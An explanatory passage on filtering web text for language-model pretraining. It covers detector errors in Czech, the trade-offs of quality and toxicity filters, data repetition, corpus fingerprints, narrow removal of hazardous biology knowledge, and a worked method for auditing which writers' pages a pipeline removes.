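The English results may not apply to other languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech. The table gives the average log-perplexity of the essays (lower means more predictable).

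| Language of essays | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.50 | 2.99 |
| Czech | 3.48 | 3.19 |

Non-native writers' text was more predictable than native writers' text in English but less predictable in Czech. Al Ali and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. A small vocabulary makes text easier to predict, while grammatical mistakes make it harder. The mistakes matter more in Czech because its word endings are complicated. They tested three kinds of detector and found no systematic bias against non-native writers.

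One simple Czech detector, trained mostly on news and magazines, was 99% accurate on similar text but wrongly flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. Poor accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of writing is a more immediate danger for corpus builders than bias against non-native writers, because a language with few labelled examples may have them for only one or two kinds of writing.

Al Ali and colleagues knew of no earlier published work on training a detector for Czech, which has about ten million speakers. Smaller languages are probably worse off. A multilingual detector may not solve this. Open Pangram misses most machine-written text that isn't in English, so deleting what it flags risks losing scarce human text for little gain.

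### What models lose

Discarding human text doesn't always make a model worse. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. They used an older quality classifier, which favours pages like Wikipedia and books, and a toxicity classifier trained on online comments. The table shows how filtering C4 changed performance on questions from different fields, compared with a model trained on all the text.

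| Text removed | Text kept | All fields | Academic | Biomedical | Books | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% | +6.4% | +6.1% | −2.2% | +0.7% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% | +0.8% | +1.7% | −6.7% | +0.8% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% | −2.7% | −2.2% | +2.1% | −4.5% |
| Most toxic, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% | −0.3% | −2.5% | −1.4% | −4.4% |
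| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% | +4.9% | +0.7% | +3.8% | −1.4% |

Mild quality filtering improved average performance, even though it removed 9% of the text. But performance on questions about books fell, and the loss grew as the filter became stricter. The benefits were also hard to predict from the classifier's scores, since academic and biomedical text scores low, yet performance on questions in those fields improved the most. A low score for a type of page therefore doesn't show that it is useless for training, which matters when a pipeline like FineWeb's removes nearly all technical documentation.

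Toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it, which matters for a model that will help moderate a forum. Removing the least toxic pages instead produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity. Quality filtering made models better at recognising toxic text but also more likely to write it.

All of these models are small by current standards, and the changes of a point or two may be due to chance. The results still show that a builder needs to test abilities separately, because the average score can rise while one ability declines.

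### Running short of unique text

Strict filtering also limits how long a model can train before it has to repeat data. Su and colleagues argue in their Nemotron-CC paper that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-baseline are less suitable for long training runs, such as the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1, because they discard about 90% of their text.

A training run of that length on FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens alone would repeat every page 11 to 12 times, well above the Olmo 3 team's limit of roughly four to seven.

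Su and colleagues report that Nemotron-CC has four times as many unique, non-synthetic tokens as DCLM-baseline, and that training on the full dataset gives a similar MMLU score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, just under half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Llama 3.1 8B, but its average lead across ten tasks was only 0.5 points. The comparison shows that a builder can keep much more of the crawl without lowering scores, but it doesn't separate the effect of keeping more human text from that of adding synthetic text.

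### Filters leave fingerprints

Filters that lead to similar benchmark scores can still produce noticeably different text. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small model to identify whether a passage came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb. It was correct 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, even though all three corpora come from Common Crawl and were filtered with broadly similar rules.

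Two machine learning researchers averaged 63% accuracy when telling C4 text from FineWeb text, while the model reached about 87%. Its accuracy fell to 72% when Mansour and Heckel removed the formatting, and a method that only counted words reached 63%. The corpora therefore differ in vocabulary and content as well as formatting.

Models trained on these corpora reproduce the differences. The classifier distinguished original text from DCLM-baseline, RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu with 89.8% accuracy. When Mansour and Heckel gave it text generated by models trained on those corpora, it identified the right corpus 89.2% of the time.

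A dataset's fingerprint isn't harmful in itself, and part of DCLM-baseline's is just extra line breaks from its extraction software. But if many builders use the same filter, their models will share its biases. Those models' output then returns to the web, where a filter with the same biases may favour it again.

### Filters with a narrow target

Some filters seem to do little harm to a model's other abilities. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it with up to 300 million tokens of further training. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Anthropic reported a similar result in 2025 after filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's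 accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell by a third relative to chance, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks.

Filtering out dangerous biology is easier than filtering out machine-written text. Dangerous biology is a small subject with its own vocabulary, so most mistakes affect pages on related subjects, such as virology papers. Machine-written text covers every subject, so a detector can wrongly remove any kind of page. The usual benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, and would probably not reveal the loss of a dialect or a region's websites. The results are a good reason to aim a filter at a specific harm where possible, but they don't show that broad filters are harmless.

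### When removing machine-written text narrows a corpus

Machine-written text can itself narrow a corpus, by crowding out human writing and through model collapse. Removing it should therefore help rare kinds of human writing, but only if the detector classifies them as human.

Suppose 24% of a crawl is machine-written, and a detector catches 72% of that and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages. It then flags about 21% of the crawl. Deleting the flagged pages will increase a rare, human-only dialect's share of the corpus if the detector flags less than about 21% of that dialect's pages, and reduce it if the detector flags more.

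| Dialect pages wrongly flagged | Dialect's share before | Dialect's share after | Change in number of dialect pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1% | 1.20% | −4.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.13% | −10% |
| 30% | 1% | 0.88% | −30% |

In the last row, deleting flagged pages makes the corpus narrower than leaving the machine-written text in. In the first two rows, the model still sees fewer distinct examples of the dialect, which may matter more than the dialect's share of the corpus if there were few examples to begin with. Repeating the surviving pages can't replace the variety of the lost ones. If the builder doesn't know the false-positive rate for a group of pages, down-weighting flagged pages is safer than deleting them.

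### Auditing the cost

A builder can find out whose writing a pipeline removes by combining the methods of these audits:

1. Save a random sample of the pages that each stage removes, and another of the pages it keeps.
2. Label each page's language or dialect, topic and type of author, using the site's own "about" page where there is one.
3. For authorship, rely on pages from before ChatGPT or on authors who can confirm how they wrote the page. A detector's verdict can't serve as the label in a test of that detector.
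4. Hide the filter's decision and ask at least two readers the questions that Stranisci and colleagues used: would you remove this, what harm could keeping it do, and what harm could removing it do? Readers should include people who know the dialect or subject.
5. Estimate each group's survival rate, then compare groups on the same topic and with pages of similar length.

The sample of kept pages is essential, because removed pages alone can't give a rate. Suppose a quality classifier keeps 100,000 of a million pages, and the builder labels 1,000 kept and 1,000 removed pages. (The numbers are invented.)

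| | Pages in one dialect | All other pages |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample of kept pages | 10 | 990 |
| In the sample of removed pages | 30 | 970 |
| Estimated number kept | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Estimated number removed | 27,000 | 873,000 |
| Removal rate | 96.4% | 89.8% |
| Survival rate | 3.6% | 10.2% |

The removal rates look similar, but pages in the dialect survive only about a third as often as the others. Survival rates show such differences more clearly when a filter is strict. The estimate is rough because it depends on just ten kept pages. Sampling error alone means the true survival rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, so the builder should label more pages from small groups before acting on the estimate.

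Small differences also compound over several stages. Suppose a group's pages survive the language filter 0.8 times as often as other pages, the quality classifier 0.5 times as often and the detector 0.9 times as often. Their relative survival is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.36, and a group that started with 5% of the pages ends with about 1.9%. The builder can see where to correct this by measuring each stage. Here, a separate threshold for the quality classifier would help more than any change to the detector.
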